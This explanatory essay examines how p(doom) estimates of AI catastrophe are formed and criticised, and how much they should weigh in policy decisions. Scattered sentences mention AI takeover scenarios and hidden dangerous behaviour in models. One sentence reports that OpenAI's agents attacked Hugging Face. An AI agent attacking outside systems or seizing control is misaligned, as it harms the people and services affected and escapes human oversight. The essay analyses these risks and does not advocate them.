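A subheading in the Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* describes Hubinger's figure as slightly less than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 football playoffs. The comparison is partly a joke, but it treats the two numbers as the same kind of thing. Bookmakers can check their odds against the results every season, while Hubinger has no similar results to check his estimate against.

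Axios suggested that a 10% estimate can be researchers' shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but that almost everyone else hears it as a safety warning, because hardly anybody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe.

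The same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. If one type of aircraft has crashed on 100 of its first 1,000 flights, an engineer would put the chance of a crash on the next flight at 10%, and ten more safe flights would lower that only to 9.9% (100 in 1,010). For a second type that has never flown, another engineer also says 10%, but she gives her opinion only as much weight as a record of one crash in ten flights. Ten safe flights would lower her estimate to 5% (1 in 20).

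Hubinger's 10% is like the second engineer's estimate. Readers can reasonably expect him to change it considerably, up or down, as he learns more, and a difference between his 10% and someone else's 8% means very little. Shendruk draws a similar contrast between a century of aviation safety data and p(doom), which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that forecasters have no knowledge that would make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's.

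But a passenger who accepts both engineers' judgments should expect a 10% chance of dying on the next flight in either aircraft. It is therefore reasonable for people outside the laboratories to find the 10% alarming, although they are mistaken if they think somebody measured it. Researchers who use the number to express uncertainty have no reason to be less alarmed than the public, unless they think the real figure is lower.

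The *Newsnight* interview contained both reactions. Hinton rejected a figure as low as 1% because, he said, nobody had ever created beings that might soon be smarter than people, and nobody knew what would happen. Derbyshire reacted as most people would if an engineer gave them the same odds for an aircraft. Uncertainty alone does not imply 10% or any other number. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project shared Hinton's uncertainty about future AI, but they started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and arrived at estimates far below 1%.

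Axios's comparison with Boeing is more accurate than many of the headlines because it is about the next generation of aircraft rather than the current one. Hubinger made the same distinction when he said that the risk from present models was low. But the comparison is misleading in one respect, because a manufacturer can test a new aircraft without passengers and learn from a crash, whereas nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

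### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* records how one audience's estimates changed after it heard the argument for a high probability. At the event, held at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case for expecting extinction from sufficiently advanced AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

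Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped evaluate the effect of his own talk. The audience was self-selected. About 180 people attended, and the analysis covers the 89 whose answers from before and after the event the researchers could match.

Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterward. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper summarizes as a rise from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

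The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject, by their own account:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

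(The remaining participant had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

People who knew little started with much the same estimates as those who knew a lot, so the event itself seems to have produced the difference. Newcomers may have changed their minds more because they were hearing strong arguments that the others had already taken into account, or because they were less able to see weaknesses in the arguments. The results fit both explanations. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, and the paper rightly treats it as weak evidence.

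The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence grew most among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But people would probably also feel more confident if a skilled speaker had persuaded them with bad arguments, so the increase doesn't show whether the new estimates were better.

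The paper acknowledges that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher risk, even in an anonymous survey. The study also had no comparison group that heard a skeptic or heard no talk, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the question and then answering it again.

Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already high and rose only from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

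### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics of p(doom) often argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Shendruk makes the same argument about the September 2026 posts. She cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, and her examples of present harm include a self-driving car that struck a child and a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million.

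*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked.

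Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias in AI systems, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. In a statement published by the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

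This is better evidence about cause and effect than the Harvard survey, because Hoes and Gilardi could compare people who had read different headlines. It is also narrower, because participants could say they were worried about both kinds of risk, while newspapers have limited space, foundations limited money and legislatures limited time. The anthropomorphism review notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. That argument and the experimental results could both be correct, since an official with time for one bill has to choose between two problems even if voters care about both.

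Talking about extinction may also be a poor way to turn public concern into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. They argue that messages about closer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships or mental health, raise concern more, and their own message testing supports this.

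Ten months later, Coxon's post spread further than any of the explanations from Trippenbach and colleagues would suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had succeeded when so many earlier warnings had not. Part of the answer may be that, as Axios noted, Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers. The post drew 150 million views in a few days, but views are not sustained mobilization, so its success does not refute Trippenbach and colleagues.

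## Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy

A government that restricts AI because of an estimated 10% chance of catastrophe is relying on somebody's judgment, and people burdened by the restrictions may ask how that person arrived at the number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no published estimate has an adequate justification.

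Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because others can ignore the tip, but people can't ignore a law. If a government restricted the release of open AI models, which anyone can download, the people and companies that benefit from them would lose something now because of a speculative future risk. The government would owe them an explanation, which it would have to get from the forecaster. A forecaster could appeal to past frequencies, a theory, or a record of good judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction from AI.

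Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as help for companies and other private decision-makers. In a preface to the 2026 reissue, they add that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead and aren't trying to make safety advocates stop using probabilities. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. He and Kapoor want the people who receive extinction estimates, especially policymakers, to recognize that no validated model or method produced those estimates.

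### The search for a reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different one might change a car-accident estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have used extinct animals, past technological transformations and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, and the choice changes the estimate far more.

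A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, an EA Forum post, notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. At that rate, the risk of human extinction from 2022 to 2100 would be under 0.01%, roughly a fiftieth of the superforecasters' median for AI alone. But that rate comes from species that weren't building a technology that might replace them. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project preferred a narrower reference class, the large mammals that met humans for the first time, many of which died out. The estimated probability can therefore be almost zero or high, depending on which mammals are counted.

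Past technological transformations, such as the industrial revolution, never caused human extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, a common formula for such cases, puts the chance that an event will happen next time at 1 / (n + 2) if it did not happen on n earlier occasions. The formula gives 25% if farming and industry are the only comparable transformations, and about 1% if 100 major inventions are comparable. However dangerous the past had been, the historical record would contain no human extinctions, because nobody would have survived one to write about it. Past technologies such as the steam engine also could not pursue goals of their own, which is what worries people most about advanced AI.

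Researchers can estimate the risk of very deadly accidents by plotting how often accidents kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people and extending the line to larger death tolls. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish such a trend. Extrapolating from those deaths anyway would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would reflect present technology, while the worry is about future systems.

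Better data would not remove the problem, because small errors grow over such a long extrapolation. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an event ten times rarer, an event that killed all 8 billion people would be 80 million times rarer than one that killed 100. If each tenfold increase made events 15 times rarer instead, extinction would be about 2 billion times rarer, and its estimated probability would be about 25 times lower.

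Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that past frequencies can't supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they accept that earlier breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insights. Carlsmith and Soares used Chernobyl and COVID-19 in this way when they argued over warning shots.

### Theories and track records

A forecaster with a reliable theory can estimate a probability without past cases. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Holmes knows that a jewel is inside one of six busts and knows how the thief is searching for it, so he can calculate that his chance of catching the thief is exactly two-thirds.

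They think something similar works for only one existential risk, asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger impacts occur. Scientists also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

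Researchers have no physics for AI comparable to that used to estimate asteroid risk. Some have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system. Carlsmith structures his argument as a deduction from six premises, but he based every probability on his own judgment.

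The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, after months of discussion, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The explanations that they and the tournament's superforecasters wrote were mostly speculation anyone could have produced. One possibility they raised was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better.

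Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also says that the superforecasters, whose estimates are low, are probably closer to the truth. The disagreement can't support that preference, because it shows only that most of the estimates must be wrong, not which ones.

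Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is almost no help in judging their estimates of very small probabilities, though a good record could otherwise make a judgment credible without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who each answer a different set of questions, where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

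These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, including around 1,000 about such rare events. The exaggeration could therefore be detected in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, though no AI forecasting tournament has included anywhere near 1,000 questions about rare events. A forecaster who did well on those questions might also be no better than others at judging the risk of human extinction from AI, which is unlike anything in the test.

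Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to rely on someone's estimates, because domain experts did worse in earlier research. Tournament results released after they first published the essay weaken the case for this preference, since the AI experts had been more accurate about AI progress.

They also suspect that most estimates are too high. One reason is self-selection in surveys of researchers, and another is that a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the safety community. Scoring rules may add to the bias. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of her range. In a note, however, they explain that such a rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range, which is also the figure an expected-value decision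 requires. Because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, they leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

### Why markets reveal so little

Prediction markets cannot settle whom to trust about the risk of extinction. In these markets, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents normally implies a chance of about 30%. But a share that pays if humanity dies out within a year is worthless even to a trader who is sure that it will, because no one would be left to collect. A share that pays if humanity survives will pay in every future in which she can spend money, so she would gladly buy it for 90 cents. The price of the extinction share should therefore stay near zero whatever traders believe.

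Two people can bet on human extinction if the pessimist is paid first. Suppose a skeptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay $200 in ten years if everyone is still alive. A pessimist who thinks there is a 60% chance of extinction expects to repay $80 on average. The bet is a loan at about 7% a year, so perhaps ordinary interest rates already contain information about the risk of extinction.

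Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to kill them soon or to make them much richer. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to become much richer want to save less or borrow against their future income. In a standard simplified model, the real rate is roughly ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how strongly people want to spread their consumption evenly over time. If γ is 1 and people come to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, the rate rises by eight percentage points.

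In an earlier version on the EA Forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The same formula shows that interest rates are a poor test of most p(doom) figures. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the lower limit of Evan Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year. If every investor believed it, δ would add only about one percentage point to the rate, and government borrowing or central bank policy can move rates by as much. A 70% chance within a decade would add about 12 points, which would be easy to detect. Low rates are decent evidence that investors do not expect near-certain doom or explosive growth soon, but they are compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming.

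High interest rates would be even harder to interpret, because they could reflect expected growth as well as expected catastrophe. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models another possible cause, which is competition to accumulate wealth before the technology arrives. In the model, AI takes over paid work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems, with wealthier households controlling more of them. The competition alone could push interest rates to 10–16%.

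Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between growth and interest rates because economic growth can take different forms. If AI's main benefit were medicines that nobody can buy yet, for example, people might save more to afford them later. Pessimists also may not behave as the model assumes. Someone who thinks doom is likely would still have her debts if she is wrong, so she may plan mainly for the futures in which she survives.

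Investors may also never have considered the question. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a LessWrong version of the argument, disagreed about whether this matters. One held that anyone who says the market has not thought about AI is rejecting the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the theory that prices already reflect available information. Another replied that traders might ignore the subject because they see no way to profit from it. A trader who bets on higher interest rates because she expects extinction benefits only if other investors come to agree with her early enough for her to spend the money.

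### Deciding without a number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide whether to act. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price says that in hazardous activities from aviation to zoo-keeping, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Under this rule, officials who ignore a risk of extinction are treating it as extremely improbable, whether or not they write down a figure.

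Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments on their essay that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident in those claims either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

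Officials can agree with Price's rule that extinction by AI is not improbable enough to ignore without any idea whether the probability is 1% or 30%, so the rule does not support the 10% figure. It justifies paying attention to the risk, but a government needs much more justification to ban a technology.

Another argument for numbers is that words hide disagreement. Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with noticing that experts often make predictions too vague for anyone to check, for example that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers just as differently. They cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But this example supports Tetlock, because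 if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities also complement scenario planning and make forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can earn credibility on questions about AI progress, but doubt that success on those questions is evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

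Defenders of the estimates also point out that other fields have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. Engineers estimate the chance of an unprecedented nuclear plant accident by combining the failure rates of the plant's parts. The comparison is useful, but engineers can test valves and pumps, whereas nobody has measured how often attempts to align a superintelligent system fail.

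Pandemics are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor consider a well-grounded risk. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), cites a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank that warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and governments never carried out most of these recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the effective altruism community for its work on this problem and say its expected-value calculations are good at showing how unprepared the world is. But they reject extending this reasoning to extinction by AI.

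The pandemic example also suggests that a better estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe might not change policy much. Most governments did too little about pandemics even though they had credible estimates of the risk and a cheap remedy.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the extinction warnings of September 2026 sincere but mistaken, and counterproductive for AI safety. They think governments are drastically underinvesting in protection against risks that AI amplifies, including cyberattacks, and they take seriously Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But they doubt that more alarming public statements lead to better policy. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of respondents name AI or computer technology as the most important issue, though many say they are concerned when asked about AI directly. OpenAI's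 agents actually attacked Hugging Face in July, but the attack received far less attention than Coxon's resignation.

### Whether the numbers help the discussion

Harford's main complaint is that p(doom) is not much use. He asks what a sensible estimate would look like when nobody can wait to see whether it was right. He also thinks accuracy would not be enough, and retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have failed the company, because its planners had not seriously considered that people might get that power from laptops and game consoles. Harford wants serious discussion of how to regulate AI and prevent catastrophe, and he suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures may be a way of avoiding that discussion.

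A single probability of catastrophe can hide which outcome a policy should address. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Taboo p(doom)* notes that two people who give the same figure may need different policies if one fears extinction and the other disempowerment.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the risk is harder to separate from the countermeasures for AI than for asteroids. Analysts can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline because, as Christiano also noted, companies will put some effort into controlling their systems anyway.

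The mathematician Timothy Gowers also starts from uncertainty, but he treats it as a reason to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He is too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk, but he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure holds for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of everyone alive is more than eight million people.

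Gowers's argument requires an estimate only of how much the work would reduce the risk, not of the total risk. But the reduction is at least as hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. With billions of lives at stake, a very small probability can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. Their warning applies less strongly to Gowers than to someone who wants to ban AI, because mathematicians who choose to study safety do not restrict anyone's freedom.

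In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King, who wants to slow AI down before it kills everyone, objects to the term for largely strategic reasons. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, so a strange claim is easy to dismiss when it is stated as a probability. Campaigners warned the world about climate change and nuclear war without making the public debate about specific numbers. He also thinks that p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss everyone who uses it as a "doomer". He would rather tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

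A commenter replied that people could answer such a sentence by saying that all technologies are risky and we are still here, and saw no way to respond without probabilities. King accepted this, but said that the other person would then have been the one to raise probability. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for giving a number for a different reason. It says that most people have never heard the arguments and don't know how worried people in the field are, so giving an honest figure informs them and lets them ask "why?".

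The events of September 2026 give some support to both views. Coxon's post contained no number and reached a very large audience, as King might have hoped. But Hubinger's "more than 10%" was a specific claim that interviewers could put to other experts, and Hinton had to say whether he found it reasonable.

### What would count as a better estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects as evidence for policy if the outcome is unambiguous and matters outside the test. They use a Metaculus question to show how hard it is to define such an outcome. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider nearly useless for predicting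 even whether AI will replace workers. They would rather measure how AI changes the way people do their jobs.

They ask those who forecast extinction itself to explain their process and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is sufficient. They cite the 2022 tournament as a good example of this transparency, though they still don't trust its numbers. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely combine researchers' answers. They accept that a reliable estimate might become possible one day but don't expect it.

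Lohn (2026), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probability is suited to randomness, while the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance. He would still consult experts but ask them a different question. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

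For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of safety, and ignorance. The concerned group in the 2023 project gave a median of 25%. An expert with that estimate might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Or she might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Both views give a probability of 25%, because certainty of catastrophe is a quarter of the total certainty. But the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

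Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will occur and how strong it is that one will not. The two answers would show how much evidence there is on each side, which a single probability does not. They would still be experts' judgments, so they would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor. An official who was told "between 0.1% and 99.7%" would also still have to choose a policy.

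Others would make the estimate more specific. King recommends stating exactly which future events a probability covers when talking to people who understand probabilities. Harford sees some promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses. A doctoral student whose method appears in a discussion on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter would start with the decision. He would first find the levels of risk at which people would accept larger sacrifices to reduce it, then estimate the probability using methods from engineering risk assessment. He would consider an estimate of 5% to 40% precise enough if every figure in that range led to the same choice.

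## When a different probability would change a decision

Whether an estimate of 5% to 40% is precise enough depends on the decision. Some people argue that disputes over the baseline probability, meaning the overall risk before considering what a policy would change, distract from policy. Tim Harford suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures may be a way of avoiding a serious discussion of regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, would rather ask people what minimum policy would prevent extinction. A skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A commenter on an article by Hanania similarly argued that a risk of either 2% or 17% should lead people to try to cut it by a few orders of magnitude.

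Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, so they do not settle this question. But simple arithmetic shows which decisions depend on the baseline.

### Weighing a measure's cost against the risk it removes

Suppose the baseline probability of a catastrophe is p and a measure would remove a share r of that risk. The measure then lowers the probability by p × r. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the measure avoids an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth its cost C if

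p × r > C / L.

Dividing both sides by r gives the break-even baseline, which is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure pays for itself.

A program of safety tests might use up 0.1% of what is at stake and remove 5% of the risk. It would then break even at a baseline probability of catastrophe of 0.1% / 5%, or 2%. Someone with a baseline of 5% would expect the program to avoid a loss of 0.25% of what is at stake, and someone with a baseline of 70% would expect it to avoid 3.5%. Both figures are above 0.1%, so the two should agree to the program even though one thinks a catastrophe is 14 times as likely.

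A long pause in AI development might mean losing 10% of what is at stake but halve the risk of catastrophe. The pause breaks even if the probability of catastrophe without it is 20% (10% / 50%). Someone who puts that baseline at 10% expects the pause to save 5% of what is at stake, which is less than the 10% lost, and should reject it. Someone who puts it at 70% expects to save 35% and should accept. These two people need to argue about the baseline because their decision depends on it.

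A disagreement about the baseline therefore matters if the break-even figure lies between the two estimates. Both measures above have break-even figures between 1% and 25%, so people with those two estimates would disagree about even the cheap one. At Yann LeCun's figure of under 0.01%, neither measure is close to being worth its cost. The skeptic who thought 1% and 25% called for the same policy was right only about measures that are worth their cost at 1% or not worth it even at 25%.

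Personal decisions follow the same pattern. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the mathematical safety institute that Timothy Gowers advises, announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety right after receiving a Fields Medal. According to Gowers, Tsimerman was very worried about extinction but also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked, which made the change easier. Gowers could join the advisory panel without settling on a probability because he had to do little as a member. He had long avoided studying the risk, partly because he feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to make a big effort to reduce it.

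The rule counts only the reduction in risk, even though a measure may have other benefits. It also treats a 1% chance of losing everything as just as bad as a certain loss of 1%, which many people would dispute when losing everything means human extinction.

### A high baseline with little to be done about it

The share of the risk that a measure would remove can matter more to a decision than the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 70% but thinks a research program would remove only 1% of the risk should spend at most 0.7% of the value at stake on the program. Someone who puts it at 5% but thinks the program would remove 40% of the risk should spend up to 2%, almost three times as much.

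People who give high estimates often doubt particular remedies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, making AI companies slightly more careful would remove very little of the risk, while an effective ban would remove most of it. A more optimistic researcher may think alignment is difficult but solvable and want to spend far more on research. A funder who knew only their p(doom) figures would probably guess wrong about who wanted to spend more on research.

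People with very different baselines can also agree that a measure would achieve little. In the 2023 project, the median concerned participant had a baseline of about 25% and the median skeptic had one of about 0.1%, but neither expected the risk to be lower if a law required tests before deployment.

Estimates of a measure's effect are also unreliable, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how many an audit or a treaty would have prevented. But people can test some relevant claims in advance, such as whether auditors find dangerous behavior that developers have deliberately hidden in a model.

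### Forecasts that already count on regulation

A low probability of catastrophe can be misleading if the forecaster expects governments to act. Suppose the risk is 40% without a policy and 5% with it, and there is an 80% chance that governments will adopt it. The overall forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%.

The forecast of 12% is low because the policy will probably pass. If politicians all concluded from the 12% that the policy was hardly necessary, it would fail and the risk would be 40%. Passing the policy lowers the risk to 5%, a reduction of 35 percentage points, which is almost three times the entire forecast.

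The baseline in the decision rule should therefore be the risk without the policy. In this example, the policy removes 35 of the 40 points, or 87.5% of the risk. If it costs 20% of what is at stake, it is worth adopting, because it avoids an expected loss of 35%. A government that used the overall forecast of 12% as its baseline would calculate a benefit of 12% × 87.5%, or 10.5%, and wrongly reject the policy.

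Another reader of Hanania's article suspected that some optimistic forecasts already account for the possibility that governments will ban or seriously restrict AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030, which is some evidence that forecasters expect such action.

Expected efforts to prevent a catastrophe can greatly lower an estimate of its probability. Paul Christiano gave a 15% probability of human-built AI systems taking over, but said it would be something like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. Citing his 15% as a reason to stop trying would be a mistake, because the figure already includes the reduction in risk he expects from those efforts.

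Supporters of regulation can make the opposite mistake. Once the policy in the example is in force, the baseline risk for any further measure is 5%. A second measure that halves the remaining risk would remove 20 percentage points if governments adopted it alone, but only 2.5 points if they adopted it after the first policy. A campaigner who still uses the 40% baseline will overstate the second measure's benefit eightfold.

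The two conditional figures must also describe the effect of the policy itself, not of an accident that led governments to adopt it.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

Restricting AI also gives up some of its benefits, and economists have tried to calculate how much risk those benefits could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

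Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk of extinction therefore costs each person the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain from the AI, so society should use it. A 2% risk costs 12%, so society should never start using it. The decision changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year (10% / 6).

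How long society should continue depends on how quickly additional wealth loses its value, which economists express as a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and even infinite wealth cannot raise well-being above a fixed ceiling. As people get richer, they need additional consumption less and have more to lose by dying, so at some point another year of growth is no longer worth the risk. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

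| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so the results are not a recommendation to accept any particular risk. But they show that a small disagreement about the probability can reverse a decision. Over a decade, yearly risks of 1% and 2% add up to about 10% and 18%. If two people both have a risk aversion of 1, the one who estimates 1% a year should want to use the AI for 40 years, while the one who estimates 2% should want to shut it down immediately.

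People who agree about the risk can also disagree about the decision. In Jones's model, poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people, so they have more reason to gamble. He also finds that a much larger risk of extinction can be acceptable if AI extends people's lives. For example, if AI raised everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, someone who cared only about their expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately. That calculation gives no weight to people who have not been born yet.

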